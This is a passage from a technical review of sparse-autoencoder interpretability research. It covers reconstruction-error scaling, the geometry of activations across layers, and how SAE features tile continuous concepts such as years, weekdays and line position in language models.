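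Such tiling can still give a low error. If the SAE divided its 512 features evenly, each manifold would get ten or eleven, and ten tiles on a circle leave only about 3 percent of the variance unexplained. So an SAE with $K = 4$ could reconstruct many of the mixtures fairly well without capturing the manifolds.

The peak near $K = 4$ may therefore reflect how the restricted R² works more than how well the SAEs capture the manifolds. A coarse tiling with four features scores almost as high as an exact code, and the measure penalises every feature beyond the first $n$, even when all of them belong to the same manifold. A measure of grouping doesn't penalise the extra features. If an SAE with $K = 10$ used six features for each circle, the groups could be very clear while the restricted R² with two features stayed below 0.5. This would reconcile the two figures, but it is a conjecture about what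 the trained SAEs learned.

The clearest groups appeared with two to four active features per manifold, which is close to the average embedding dimension. Bhalla and colleagues kept the dictionary at 512 features, so they didn't test whether a larger one would change this range. If the range also held in a language model, a budget of 64 active features would suit tokens that activate about 24 manifolds of this average dimension. Researchers don't know how many manifolds a typical token activates.

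## Reconstruction error across the layers of real language models

Researchers can know what a single manifold contributes to an activation in artificial data, but not in a language model. They can still measure the total error on ordinary text and how it changes with the dictionary size $N$, the sparsity budget $K$ and the layer. In Google's Gemma 2 models, larger dictionaries help least at the layers whose activations look most curved. But several other causes would produce much the same pattern. The worked figures for the scaling law, the neighbourhood estimates, the training budgets and the circle are original calculations, not published results.

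### A scaling law with a floor

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on a language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series, at a layer five sixths of the way through it. They trained each SAE until its error stopped falling and then fitted one formula to all the results. With their constants filled in, it is

$$L(N,K) = 0.61\,K^{0.26}\,N^{-\omega(K)} + 0.27\,K^{-0.085}, \qquad \omega(K) = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln K$$

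$L$ is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than predicting the average. A larger dictionary reduces the first term, at a rate set by the width exponent $\omega$. Because $\omega$ grows with $K$, adding features to the dictionary helps more when more of them can be active. In any dictionary of more than about 500 features, this growth in $\omega$ outweighs the factor $K^{0.26}$, which raises the first term as $K$ increases. The second term is the loss floor, which depends on $K$ but not on $N$.

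At $K = 50$ the exponent is 0.18, so doubling the dictionary reduces the first term by only 12 percent, and reducing it tenfold takes about 330,000 times as many features. For 32,768 features, the formula gives an error of 0.45, including the floor of 0.19. Extrapolated to 16 million features, it gives an error of 0.27 with the same floor.

Gao and colleagues did not at first expect a floor, but including one improved the fit a lot. They suggested that part of each activation might be unstructured noise, which no dictionary can compress well. In a test that Zaher and colleagues summarise, SAEs trained on pure 768-dimensional noise had a width exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small.

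However, the floor can't be a true limit. Gao and colleagues point out in a footnote that an infinitely large SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature, by having a feature for every direction. The theory of covering a manifold with tiles leads to the same conclusion. So the floor describes how the error levels off over the dictionary sizes that people have trained, and it may be a poor guide to the error of much larger ones.

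### Estimating dimension and curvature from a cloud of points

The formula comes from one layer of one model. Zaher and colleagues asked whether the exponent changes from layer to layer, and whether the shape of the activations predicts the change. They collected 50,000 activations from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and calculated four measures from each point's nearest neighbours.

Their estimate of intrinsic dimension uses the distances from a point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and to its second nearest, $r_2$. On a $d$-dimensional manifold the number of points within a radius $r$ grows as $r^d$. If the points are spread evenly nearby, it follows that

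$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > t\right) = t^{-d}$$

In two dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically 41 percent farther away than its nearest, but in 20 dimensions it is only 3.5 percent farther. One can therefore estimate the dimension $d$ from these ratios without knowing the manifold's shape.

To measure curvature, they take a point's 30 nearest neighbours and find the flat space that fits them best, with as many dimensions as the layer's estimated intrinsic dimension. They record the share of the neighbours' variance outside this space, repeat the calculation with 200 neighbours, and subtract the first share from the second. The difference, which they call multi-scale curvature, is positive on a curved manifold because the wider neighbourhood bends further away from any flat space. A second curvature measure, tangent variation, compares the best-fitting flat spaces at neighbouring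 points and is zero when they are parallel. The remaining measure, heterogeneity, is how much the estimated dimension varies within a neighbourhood.

These estimates are unreliable in high dimensions. In 20 dimensions, a neighbourhood of 200 points has a radius only about 10 percent larger than one of 30 points, so the two scales are nearly the same. The number of neighbours also affects the result. Thirty neighbours can spread over at most 30 directions, so a flat space of 20 or so dimensions accounts for most of their variance whatever the shape, while 200 neighbours can spread over far more. Multi-scale curvature would be about 0.4 even for a flat, structureless cloud in a few thousand dimensions. A high value may therefore indicate noise or many independent concepts instead of a bend.

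### From 844 autoencoders to one exponent per layer

The 844 SAEs came from Gemma Scope and covered all 26 layers of the 2B model and all 42 layers of the 9B model. Zaher and colleagues measured each SAE's error on documents they had not used for the geometry. They divided each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation, and left out the top and bottom 5 percent of tokens because a few activations of unusual length can dominate the average.

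They first fit the scaling law at each layer without its floor, which gives one value of $\omega$ per layer at $K = 50$. They then use linear regression to predict these values from the logarithms of the four measures. The table gives the share of the variation in $\omega$ that each measure explains, both when the regression is fitted to all the layers and when it predicts each layer from a fit to the others.

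| Measure | 2B, explained | 2B, left-out layers | 9B, explained | 9B, left-out layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Tangent variation | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| All four | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The exponent is smaller where measured curvature is higher, so a larger dictionary helps less there. The exponent starts high at the first layers, falls towards the middle of the network, and peaks again about five sixths of the way through, within about 0.03 of the value for GPT-4. A regression fitted to multi-scale curvature in one Gemma model also predicts the exponents in the other, explaining 92 percent of the variation in the 9B model and 97 percent in the 2B model.

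These numbers are less impressive than they look, because neighbouring layers are nearly copies of each other. Almost any two quantities that change smoothly with depth will correlate, and a left-out layer is easy to predict from the layers on either side. Zaher and colleagues therefore made the test harder by dividing each network into four blocks of consecutive layers, holding out one block at a time, and also dropping the layers next to it from the training data. They compared geometry as a predictor with several functions of depth alone.

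| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, all layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, straight line | 0.47 | −1.05 | 0.40 | −1.81 |
| Depth, cubic | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, flexible curve (spline) | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

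A negative score means the prediction is worse than always guessing the average. Dimension and curvature together still predict most of the variation, and every model that uses only depth does far worse.

This is good evidence that the measures contain information about the particular layer. But the depth models had to extrapolate to held-out layers, which polynomials do badly, while the geometric models used measurements from those layers. A fairer comparison would use another property measured at the held-out layer, such as how many concepts are active per token or how much of the activation is noise. The study doesn't include one. When Zaher and colleagues instead fitted the flexible depth curve to all layers, geometry could not predict the residuals, and depth could not predict the residuals from the geometric fit either.

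### Two dictionary sizes, uneven training and fitted floors

For most layers, the study could use Gemma Scope SAEs of only two sizes: about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the 2B model, and about 16,000 and 131,000 for the 9B model. The exponent at these layers is therefore the slope of a line through two points, which can't distinguish a slow decline in error from a fast decline that levels off.

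Only six layers, three in each model, have enough sizes to fit a floor. At these layers, the fitted floor is higher where intrinsic dimension and multi-scale curvature are higher. At the three layers in the 2B model, the exponent $\omega$ falls from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rises when fitted without a floor, but stays between 0.38 and 0.40 when fitted with one. Zaher and colleagues conclude that curvature predicts the exponent mainly because higher curvature goes with a higher floor, which flattens the line between the two points. This agrees with their results on 150 synthetic manifolds, where dimension set the rate and curvature mostly affected the error that remained at the largest size.

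However, the exponents fitted with a floor are hard to reconcile with the covering theory. If flat patches cover a manifold, the error falls as $N^{-4/d}$, so the estimated dimensions of 15 to 26 at these six layers give exponents between 0.15 and 0.27. An exponent of 0.4 would require a dimension of about 10. The exponents fitted without a floor fit the theory better, possibly because a fitted floor absorbs part of a slow decline and makes the rest look steeper.

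The larger dictionaries may also have been trained on too few tokens. Google trained the SAEs with up to 16,000 features on 4 billion tokens, those with 32,000 to 524,000 on 8 billion, and those with a million on 16 billion. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs grows roughly as $N^{0.65}$. If 4 billion is enough for the smallest of these dictionaries, the larger one in the 2B comparison got about 80 percent of the tokens it needed, and the larger one in the 9B comparison got about half. At the first two layers of the 9B model, the larger dictionary had a higher error than the smaller one at $K = 50$.

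Zaher and colleagues argue that because the training schedule is the same at every layer, it affects the absolute exponents but not their link with geometry. That would be right if SAEs learned equally fast at every layer. But if they learn more slowly where activations are more complicated, unfinished training alone could make the exponent smaller there.

Zaher and colleagues have also softened their claims since the first version. The earlier abstract described "a transferable geometric law" and an irreducible residual that any sparse linear approximation of a curved manifold "must leave behind". The revised abstract describes a residual that such approximations "can leave behind". It also reports the comparison with depth and the synthetic manifolds, which the earlier one doesn't mention. The evidence supports the weaker wording, though it still comes from two models in one family, with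 one type of SAE.

### Linear and non-linear error

One can also look for structure in the error itself. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector $e = x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. (Engels also led the work on circular weekdays.) They fitted the matrix $B$ that best predicts $e$ from $x$, which splits the error into two parts:

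$$e = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear}} + \underbrace{(e - Bx)}_{\text{non-linear}}$$

The linear part of the error made up between 15 and 72 percent of its variance, depending on the SAE. This is more than one might expect, since the SAE has a linear decoder and training should lead it to learn whatever a linear map can find. The size of the error was even more predictable, and large SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

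At a middle layer of each Gemma model, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the non-linear part stayed roughly constant at a fixed $K$. At the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the non-linear part fell somewhat, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. They fitted a curve to the total error at the middle layer of the 9B model, and it levelled off above the non-linear part. If that trend continues, some linear error would remain even with a very large dictionary.

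To test whether the non-linear part just contained concepts that the SAE hadn't learned yet, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the non-linear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. This suggests a real but fairly small difference between the two parts.

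The circle shows where error from curvature would appear in this split. A missing straight direction causes linear error, because the missing component is a linear function of $x$. Tiling causes almost entirely non-linear error. With $N$ evenly spaced directions and one active feature, the error grows and shrinks $N$ times around the circle, which no linear function of $x$ can reproduce. The linear share of the error equals the mean squared error, so it is 5 percent for 8 directions and 0.6 percent for 24. If SAEs tile curved concepts in language models, most of the resulting error should be non-linear.

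### What the error costs the language model

A small error could still matter a lot if it removed something the model needs. Researchers usually test this by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token. When Gao and colleagues did this with a 16-million-feature SAE in GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's training compute. By a more common measure, the same SAE preserved 98.2 percent of performance. That measure defines 0 percent as the loss when the activations are set to zero, which damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

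Reconstruction error predicts this damage well when only the dictionary size varies, but different types of SAE can do different amounts of damage at the same error. In GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs did less damage than the other types at equal error.

The non-linear error also affects the model's performance, whatever its cause. Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the non-linear part of the error back to the reconstruction, and each reduced the damage to performance roughly in proportion to the size of the part added.

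In earlier work that Engels and colleagues discuss, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did. This seemed to show that SAEs lose something especially important, and one possible cause was poor reconstruction of manifolds.

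Later work offers a less worrying explanation for why SAE errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random error mostly points in directions that the model hardly uses. As Engels and colleagues report, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Daniel Lee found in follow-up studies that SAE errors are about as harmful as errors of the same size that point along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors still damage the model's predictions, but the damage isn't specific evidence of curvature.

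### Curvature and its rivals

Rare concepts could explain much of the slow improvement without any curvature. In the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ if every concept is either present or absent, and an $\alpha$ of 0.18 would reproduce GPT-4's exponent at $K = 50$. Rare concepts are also consistent with the shrinking linear error, since the reconstruction lacks a straight direction for each concept without a feature, but they don't explain why the non-linear part hardly changes. They could also affect the geometric measures, because many concepts that vary independently make the activations look high-dimensional.

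Concepts that are active on most tokens are a better candidate for the linear error that remains. If such concepts fill many dimensions, an SAE that allows only a few active latents per token can't represent them all at once, however large its dictionary is. Unstructured noise would have a similar effect. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small, non-sparse channel to the SAE for these dimensions. SAEs learn many features that are active very often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue that these features represent something real in the model and are not accidents of training.

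The encoder seems to cause less of the error than the theory might suggest. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions of trained SAEs and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search for a better code with the same number of active features. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, and the non-linear part barely changed. When 24 directions tile a circle and two features are active, a perfect encoder would remove all the error, so the small improvement suggests that this kind of tiling is probably not the main source of non-linear error. Tiling with one active feature per concept could still be a source, because a better encoder wouldn't reduce the error in that case. The decoder directions had also been trained with the original encoder, and a dictionary trained with a better one might reduce the error further.

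Curvature probably doesn't explain most of the floor that remains at a budget of 512. That budget covers all the tangent and bending directions of a manifold with up to 30 dimensions, which is more than the estimates for any of the six Gemma layers. If GPT-4's activations have a similar dimension, the second-order residual should have disappeared by then, but the fitted floor falls only from 0.20 at $K = 32$ to 0.16 at $K = 512$. A sharper drop could have been missed, because the formula forces the floor to change smoothly with $K$.

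Geometric properties other than curvature also affect reconstruction. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) reports that increasing the separation between local groups of representations improved reconstruction. *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces* reports that, in Gemma and Qwen models, two properties of the decoder directions predicted how well a few SAE features could express a subspace that affects the model's behaviour, with a leave-one-out $R^2$ of 0.89.

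It is unclear whether the error reflects what a model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that, in many settings, reconstruction scores were similar for SAEs of trained language models and SAEs of models with random weights. Repeating the Gemma analysis on a model with random weights would help test this. If curvature predicted the exponents just as well there, the result would be about activations in general rather than learned concepts.

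Curvature is therefore still a plausible cause of some of the non-linear error, especially at the middle layers, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Even if curvature causes a lot of it, we would learn little about how well an SAE reconstructs any single concept. The estimated dimensions of 15 to 26 describe everything that varies in the activations, while a circle of weekdays needs only a few features. If an SAE reconstructs the weekdays badly, the slow scaling of the whole layer is probably not the reason.

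## How trained autoencoders represent known continuous concepts

An SAE trained on ordinary text usually spreads a continuous concept over many features, each active for only part of the concept's range. Researchers can see this by choosing a concept with known values, such as the year or the position in a line of text, and recording which features are active at each value. Several studies have found this pattern, but it is less clear how much of it comes from curvature. The worked examples on years, circles, hierarchies and ablation are original calculations, not published results.

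### Nine concepts in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text. The SAEs cover five designs (L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) and have either 32,768 or 65,536 features. All but the L1 SAEs have a sparsity budget of 64, 128 or 256. The main analysis uses the 16 SAEs that explain more than 85 percent of the variance. The test concepts include days, years, colours, temperature, age, formality, sentence length, political bias and geography.

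They measured the restricted R² for these concepts, as they had for the artificial mixtures. The score rose as they kept more features, but levelled off only well past each concept's embedding dimension. They conclude that these SAEs don't capture the manifolds compactly, and that dilution best describes how the SAEs represent them.

This result alone is fairly weak evidence. The published curve is an average over concepts and SAE designs, so it could hide a compact group of features for a simple concept like temperature. The measure also gives low scores to compact groups that contain opposite directions. In a language model, nobody knows exactly what a concept contributes to an activation, so other things that vary in the sentences can increase the number of features the concept seems to need. For example, the weekday sentences also vary the time of day. If the activation at the day's name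 also contains the time, the SAE needs extra features for it, and the circle of days will seem to need more features than it does.

Short training may have contributed too. The SAEs passed over their 500 million tokens about twice, while Google trained the smallest Gemma Scope SAEs on 4 billion. Doubling the dictionary made almost no difference to the variance explained, and in two designs it made reconstruction slightly worse:

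| Design, at $K = 128$ | Variance explained, 32,768 features | Variance explained, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.861 | 0.848 |
| BatchTopK | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| JumpReLU | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Matryoshka | 0.851 | 0.854 |

A larger dictionary can always do at least as well as a smaller one, so the first two rows suggest that training had not finished. The L1 results are harder to explain. The best L1 SAE explains 96 percent of the variance even though it has the strongest sparsity penalty in its group, and a stronger penalty should make reconstruction worse. Bhalla and colleagues don't report how many of its features are active, so it may not be very sparse.

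### Years: one feature for the digit, another for the decade

Plots of single features provide much better evidence of tiling. For each SAE, Bhalla and colleagues took the ten most important features for the years and plotted their activations against the year, which neuroscientists call a tuning curve. The features had smooth, limited peaks that overlapped. In most of the SAEs, some features were active for years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

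An SAE can represent years efficiently by combining a feature for the decade with a feature for the last digit. For 1987, it would use the features for the 1980s and for 7. If the activation for each year is the sum of a decade vector and a digit vector, 20 decade features and 10 digit features can reconstruct 200 consecutive years exactly, with two features active at a time. With only one active feature per year, the SAE would need 200 features.

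The digit features also complicate the idea that each feature covers one patch of the manifold. A feature for years ending in 7 is active at 20 separate places on a 200-year timeline. But if the years form a helix that makes one full turn every ten years, all the years ending in 7 lie on a straight line along its side, so the feature is local in activation space even though it isn't local in time.

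The division into digits and decades may simply come from Llama 3's tokenizer, a possibility that Bhalla and colleagues don't discuss. The tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7". The experiment recorded activations at the last token of the sentence, which for a four-digit year is its last digit. A feature that is active every ten years may therefore just be a feature for the token "7", and the decade features may represent the token before it. If so, the division would reveal little about how an SAE divides up a smooth curve. Repeating the experiment on GPT-2 would help test this, because its tokenizer keeps most recent years as single tokens.

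### Days: a map of the strongest feature

To map how SAE features represent the days of the week, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space of the leading principal components, ran each point through the SAE, and coloured it by its most active feature. They sized each point by how well the SAE reconstructed it, to highlight regions where real activations are likely. The features divided the space into one region for each day.

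The shapes of the regions depended on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs separated the days by angle, with wedges around the centre, while L1 SAEs separated them with flat boundaries. Some of the apparent structure therefore comes from the SAE's design rather than the language model.

A map like this always shows separate regions, because every point has one most active feature. The compact circle code with features pointing east, north, west and south would produce four wedges, although two of its features are active at almost every point. So the borders on the map don't show that only one feature is active at a time. The number of regions is more informative, because a compact code with three or four features couldn't produce seven regions.

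Finding a separate region for each day is also less surprising than finding one for each stretch of a continuous curve, because most text mentions only the seven weekdays, and one feature per day can reasonably cover them. Colour is a better test because hue varies continuously. For colours, Bhalla and colleagues found features with mixed selectivity, which responded to more than one part of the range.

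### Ten features for the position in a line

Anthropic's study of line breaks, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed account of one continuous concept in a language model. To predict where a line will end in text with a fixed line width, a model can estimate how many characters the line already contains and compare that number with the width of earlier lines. The study examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, makes this prediction, using prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

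The analysis of the model used a crosscoder with 10 million features. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE whose features can span several layers. Ten of the features had average activations that rose and fell smoothly with position in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters into the line and another from about 45 to 65, and features for later positions covered wider ranges. At most positions, two of the ten were active.

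The average activations for the 150 positions form a twisting curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Six principal components account for 95 percent of the curve's variance, so the embedding dimension is about 6. The ten features reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions, where one pair of active features replaces another.

A linear probe also predicts the number of characters with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but this does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line, because a probe reads only one direction and ignores the rest of the shape. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model needs the curve because 150 distinguishable positions on one line would require either very long activation vectors or very small gaps between neighbours. With several dimensions, the model can keep the positions apart using vectors of similar length.

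Two interventions showed that the model uses this subspace. Setting the activation's components in it to zero greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. The second intervention, on a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for a different count. Doing this in three early layers, within only six dimensions, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Both interventions acted on the subspace as a whole, so they are good evidence for the curve but don't test the features individually.

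The ten features tile the curve, because each covers only one stretch of it. They also come close to capturing it, since a compact code for a curve in six dimensions would need about ten features. With so few features, tiling and capturing are nearly the same, so a person can study all ten together. Having many more features than dimensions is a much more serious problem for interpretation than having local features alone.

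The crosscoder used strikingly few of its 10 million features to represent line position. According to the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, a common manifold might absorb a large part of the dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues found very similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes and concluded that this doesn't happen for line position. They suggest that the start of the line may help by giving the first feature a fixed place, from which the others follow. Their evidence covers one manifold in one model, and their search selected features with smooth profiles and large variation, so it may have missed some that play a smaller role.

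### The same concept in ordinary SAEs

A crosscoder is not quite an SAE, and Claude's activations are not public. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of the work with openly available models and SAEs. It used 1,000 web documents, wrapped at 150 characters, and looked for features whose average activation varied strongly with position in the line. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2, the 20 strongest features peaked at positions spread across almost the whole line. Many had the same hill-shaped tuning curves as the features in Claude, including one in Llama that peaked near character 62.

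T-Tech then projected the average activations onto the space spanned by the selected features' decoder directions. In Llama and Gemma, the projected curve nearly overlapped the original in the first five principal components. This shows that the directions span the right space, but not that the SAE's own activations put each point in the right place. The match was worse in GPT-2, probably because its representation of position is weaker. The GPT-2 models also predicted only 12 to 20 percent of line breaks correctly.

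The curves also differed in shape. Llama's first three principal components accounted for 97 percent of the variance, while Claude's curve needed six for 95 percent. The data may explain part of this difference, because T-Tech used a single line width. The number of characters so far in a line therefore always determined the number remaining, and T-Tech couldn't separate the two variables.

### What one curve costs in many pieces

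Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of describing one curve as many features a "complexity tax". This extra work is easiest to see where the model compares the position in the line with the line's width, which has its own curve and its own family of features. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, rotates one curve so that each position lines up with a slightly larger width, so the head responds most strongly when the line is almost full. Several such heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

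A description in terms of features is also correct, but it has to list how strongly each position feature interacts with each width feature. With ten of each, that makes 100 numbers, and a reader would have to notice their regular pattern. The geometric description needs only one rotation with an offset.

However, the geometric description took researchers a lot of time, and it was possible only because the count is easy to measure. Gurnee and colleagues doubt that the approach would extend easily to concepts without an obvious numerical scale. They used features alone for the parts of the task that involve word meaning.

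### How closely the directions are packed

If SAEs often divided manifolds into very fine tiles, their dictionaries would contain many nearly parallel directions. Few features in Gemma Scope had a nearly parallel neighbour, and the neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.97 were dead, so those pairs weren't working as tiles. Many of the live features in these pairs were active on single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether training began to tile a manifold in these cases and then switched off one feature of each pair when the two became too similar.

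The Gemma Scope result is compatible with the tiling in Llama, because coarse tiles don't need nearly parallel directions. Seven directions spaced evenly around a circle have a nearest-neighbour similarity of only 0.62, and 26 are needed for a similarity above 0.97. The directions are closer together if the circle lies to one side of $b$. With an offset of $\sqrt{2}$ times the radius, seven directions have a similarity of 0.87, and 15 are enough to exceed 0.97. So the result is evidence against circles with dozens of active tiles, but not against a feature for each weekday.

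High similarity between features wouldn't prove tiling either. Michaud and colleagues found that a meaningful fraction of the 7,680 features in an SAE trained on Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, had very close neighbours, but these may be duplicates. Two features that have the same direction and split the activation between them incur the same L1 penalty as one feature, so training does little to remove the copy.

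### Feature splitting and absorption

SAEs can also break up concepts through feature splitting and absorption. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower features in a larger one. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates in its place. Chanin and colleagues studied both in *A is for absorption* (2024), using features for the first letter of a word. A feature for words starting with S might activate on almost all of them but not on "short", because the feature for "short" already includes the information about its first letter.

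Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling partly explains these problems, but they offer this as an argument and don't test it.

Absorption doesn't need curvature, because the sparsity constraint can favour it even when both concepts are straight lines. Suppose a general concept has the direction $p$, a specific one has the perpendicular direction $c$, and the specific concept never occurs without the general one. The activation for the specific case is $p + c$. An SAE can use one feature for each part, with activations that add up to 2, or a single feature pointing along $p + c$, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. The single feature lowers the L1 penalty by 29 percent. In a TopK SAE, it leaves one more active feature available for something else.

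Absorption can leave gaps in how an autoencoder represents a continuous concept. Gurnee and colleagues found features for short, medium and long tokens, with overlapping ranges, but none of these features was active on some common tokens. The researchers suspect that the features specific to those tokens had partly absorbed the information about length. Someone who used only the length features would find gaps in the curve, but the gaps would come from how common the tokens are rather than from the curve's shape.

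Splitting is more closely related to tiling. When a dictionary grows from 8 directions on a circle to 24, three features covering 15 degrees each replace one covering 45 degrees. A researcher who didn't know about the circle might well call them three subtypes of a broader concept. One way to distinguish a circle from a true hierarchy is to check which features overlap. On a circle, each narrow feature overlaps with its neighbours on both sides, even when they came from different broad features. In a true hierarchy, there is no reason for subtypes of different parents to form such a chain.

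Some line-position features split by line width rather than dividing the curve more finely. Three features are all active between about 20 and 45 characters, but one is active at every line width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is most active when the line is nearly full. Curvature alone wouldn't predict this split. It is more like the combinations of values that an SAE can learn when several concepts vary at once.

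### Disagreement between training runs

*Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) shows that the features an SAE learns can also depend on the random starting point of training. This is worrying if features are supposed to be the model's own units of meaning.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that this instability could be harmless when SAEs represent a manifold. A circle has no preferred starting point, so one SAE might place three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees while another places them at 60, 180 and 300. Both reconstruct the circle exactly, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other.

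To test the idea, they compared SAEs of different designs using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. The decoder directions matched poorly, and the activations on random text matched only slightly better. On inputs from a single manifold, the activations matched strongly. They conclude that the SAEs share the geometry of each concept but not the individual features.

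This is encouraging, although some agreement was likely anyway. The sentences for one concept differ in only a few ways, so the SAEs' activations can differ in fewer ways than on random text. The comparison also mixes different designs, including two methods outside the five main types that explain only 55 to 62 percent of the variance. It therefore does not directly test why the same design gives different features when only the random starting point changes.

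Fine tiling would actually make runs agree more closely. If two SAEs each place $N$ evenly spaced directions on a circle, every direction in one is within half a tile of a direction in the other, so its best match has a similarity of at least

$$\cos(\pi / N)$$

This is 0.5 for three directions, 0.90 for seven and 0.99 for 24. A concept with one intrinsic dimension can therefore cause serious disagreement only if few features represent it. Manifolds of higher intrinsic dimension could cause more disagreement, because even many features would leave wide gaps between them.

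The freedom to rotate the directions doesn't depend on curvature either. A flat disk has the same symmetry as a circle, so an SAE could also represent it with rotated sets of directions. This freedom exists whenever a concept has two or more dimensions and no special directions within them. Line position has a special place, the beginning of the line, and the features there were similar across dictionaries. Multidimensional concepts could therefore plausibly cause some instability, but so could rare concepts that one run happens to learn and another misses.

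### Some representations may be discrete

All of this assumes that the language model's representation is continuous and that the SAE breaks it up. Some models may instead store a continuous quantity in discrete pieces that the SAE correctly recovers. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens in a model of 3D shapes in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*.

The model, Dora-VAE, turns a 3D object into a set of vectors with 64 numbers each, one for each point sampled from the object, and then rebuilds the object's shape from them. Miao and colleagues used 53,000 objects to train a BatchTopK SAE with 512 features, an average of eight of which were active per vector. Most features were active in stripes along a single axis. A high activation indicated that the point lay within a certain region, but not how far along the axis it was. One might have expected a few features whose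 activations grow along each axis, since three numbers are enough to specify a point's position.

They then gradually removed 16 features from each of the 53,000 objects, one feature at a time, and measured the error in the reconstructed object. The error typically followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, rising quickly around a transition point and then levelling off. Features that mattered more to the reconstruction had sharper transitions. As they removed a feature, parts of the object vanished and reappeared elsewhere without sliding across the space between. When they replaced one position feature with another, parts of the object moved to the new region and kept their shape.

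These results show that the features affect position, but they are weaker evidence that the model's own representation is discrete. An SAE with a small sparsity budget that tiled a continuous representation would also have features active in limited regions. The stripes could also come from the positional encoding of Dora-VAE's input coordinates. Such encodings typically consist of sine waves at several frequencies, and a feature that followed the peaks of one wave would be active in evenly spaced stripes even if the representation changed smoothly between them.

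An S-shaped curve can also arise on a perfect circle. Suppose a single feature of length 1 represents a point at 0 degrees, the rest of the activation adds a disturbance of length 0.3 at 150 degrees, and the model reads the position from the angle of their sum. Removing half the feature turns this angle by only about 20 degrees, from 11 to 32. Removing the next 40 percent turns it by 105 degrees, and removing the last 10 percent turns it by another 13. The position changes slowly, then quickly, then more slowly again, even though the representation is continuous.

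A more direct test would be to leave out the SAE, move a point along an axis in small steps, and record the model's activation at each step to see whether it changes smoothly or stays nearly constant and then jumps. The same test would work for weekdays, by changing the time in a sentence from Tuesday morning to Tuesday night. If the activation jumped at midnight and hardly moved before then, seven separate features would describe it well and should not count as a failure to capture a circle.

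### Where local features help and where they mislead

Local features help identify which variables a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. They had been looking for a single number along one direction, and hadn't separated the position in the line of text from the line's width. The features revealed both variables, so they could then look for the curves. Local features also work well for questions about a particular value, such as whether the text mentions Monday or whether a line has reached about 50 characters.

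Autoencoder features are much less useful when someone reads them one at a time. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed related to line breaks, but examples of the text that activated them didn't make the differences clear. One family tracked how much space was left when the previous line ended early. This helps the model predict the next word, because a word short enough to fit in that space would have gone on the previous line. T-Tech found the same problem with automatically generated labels, which often sounded plausible but missed the feature's role in tracking position.

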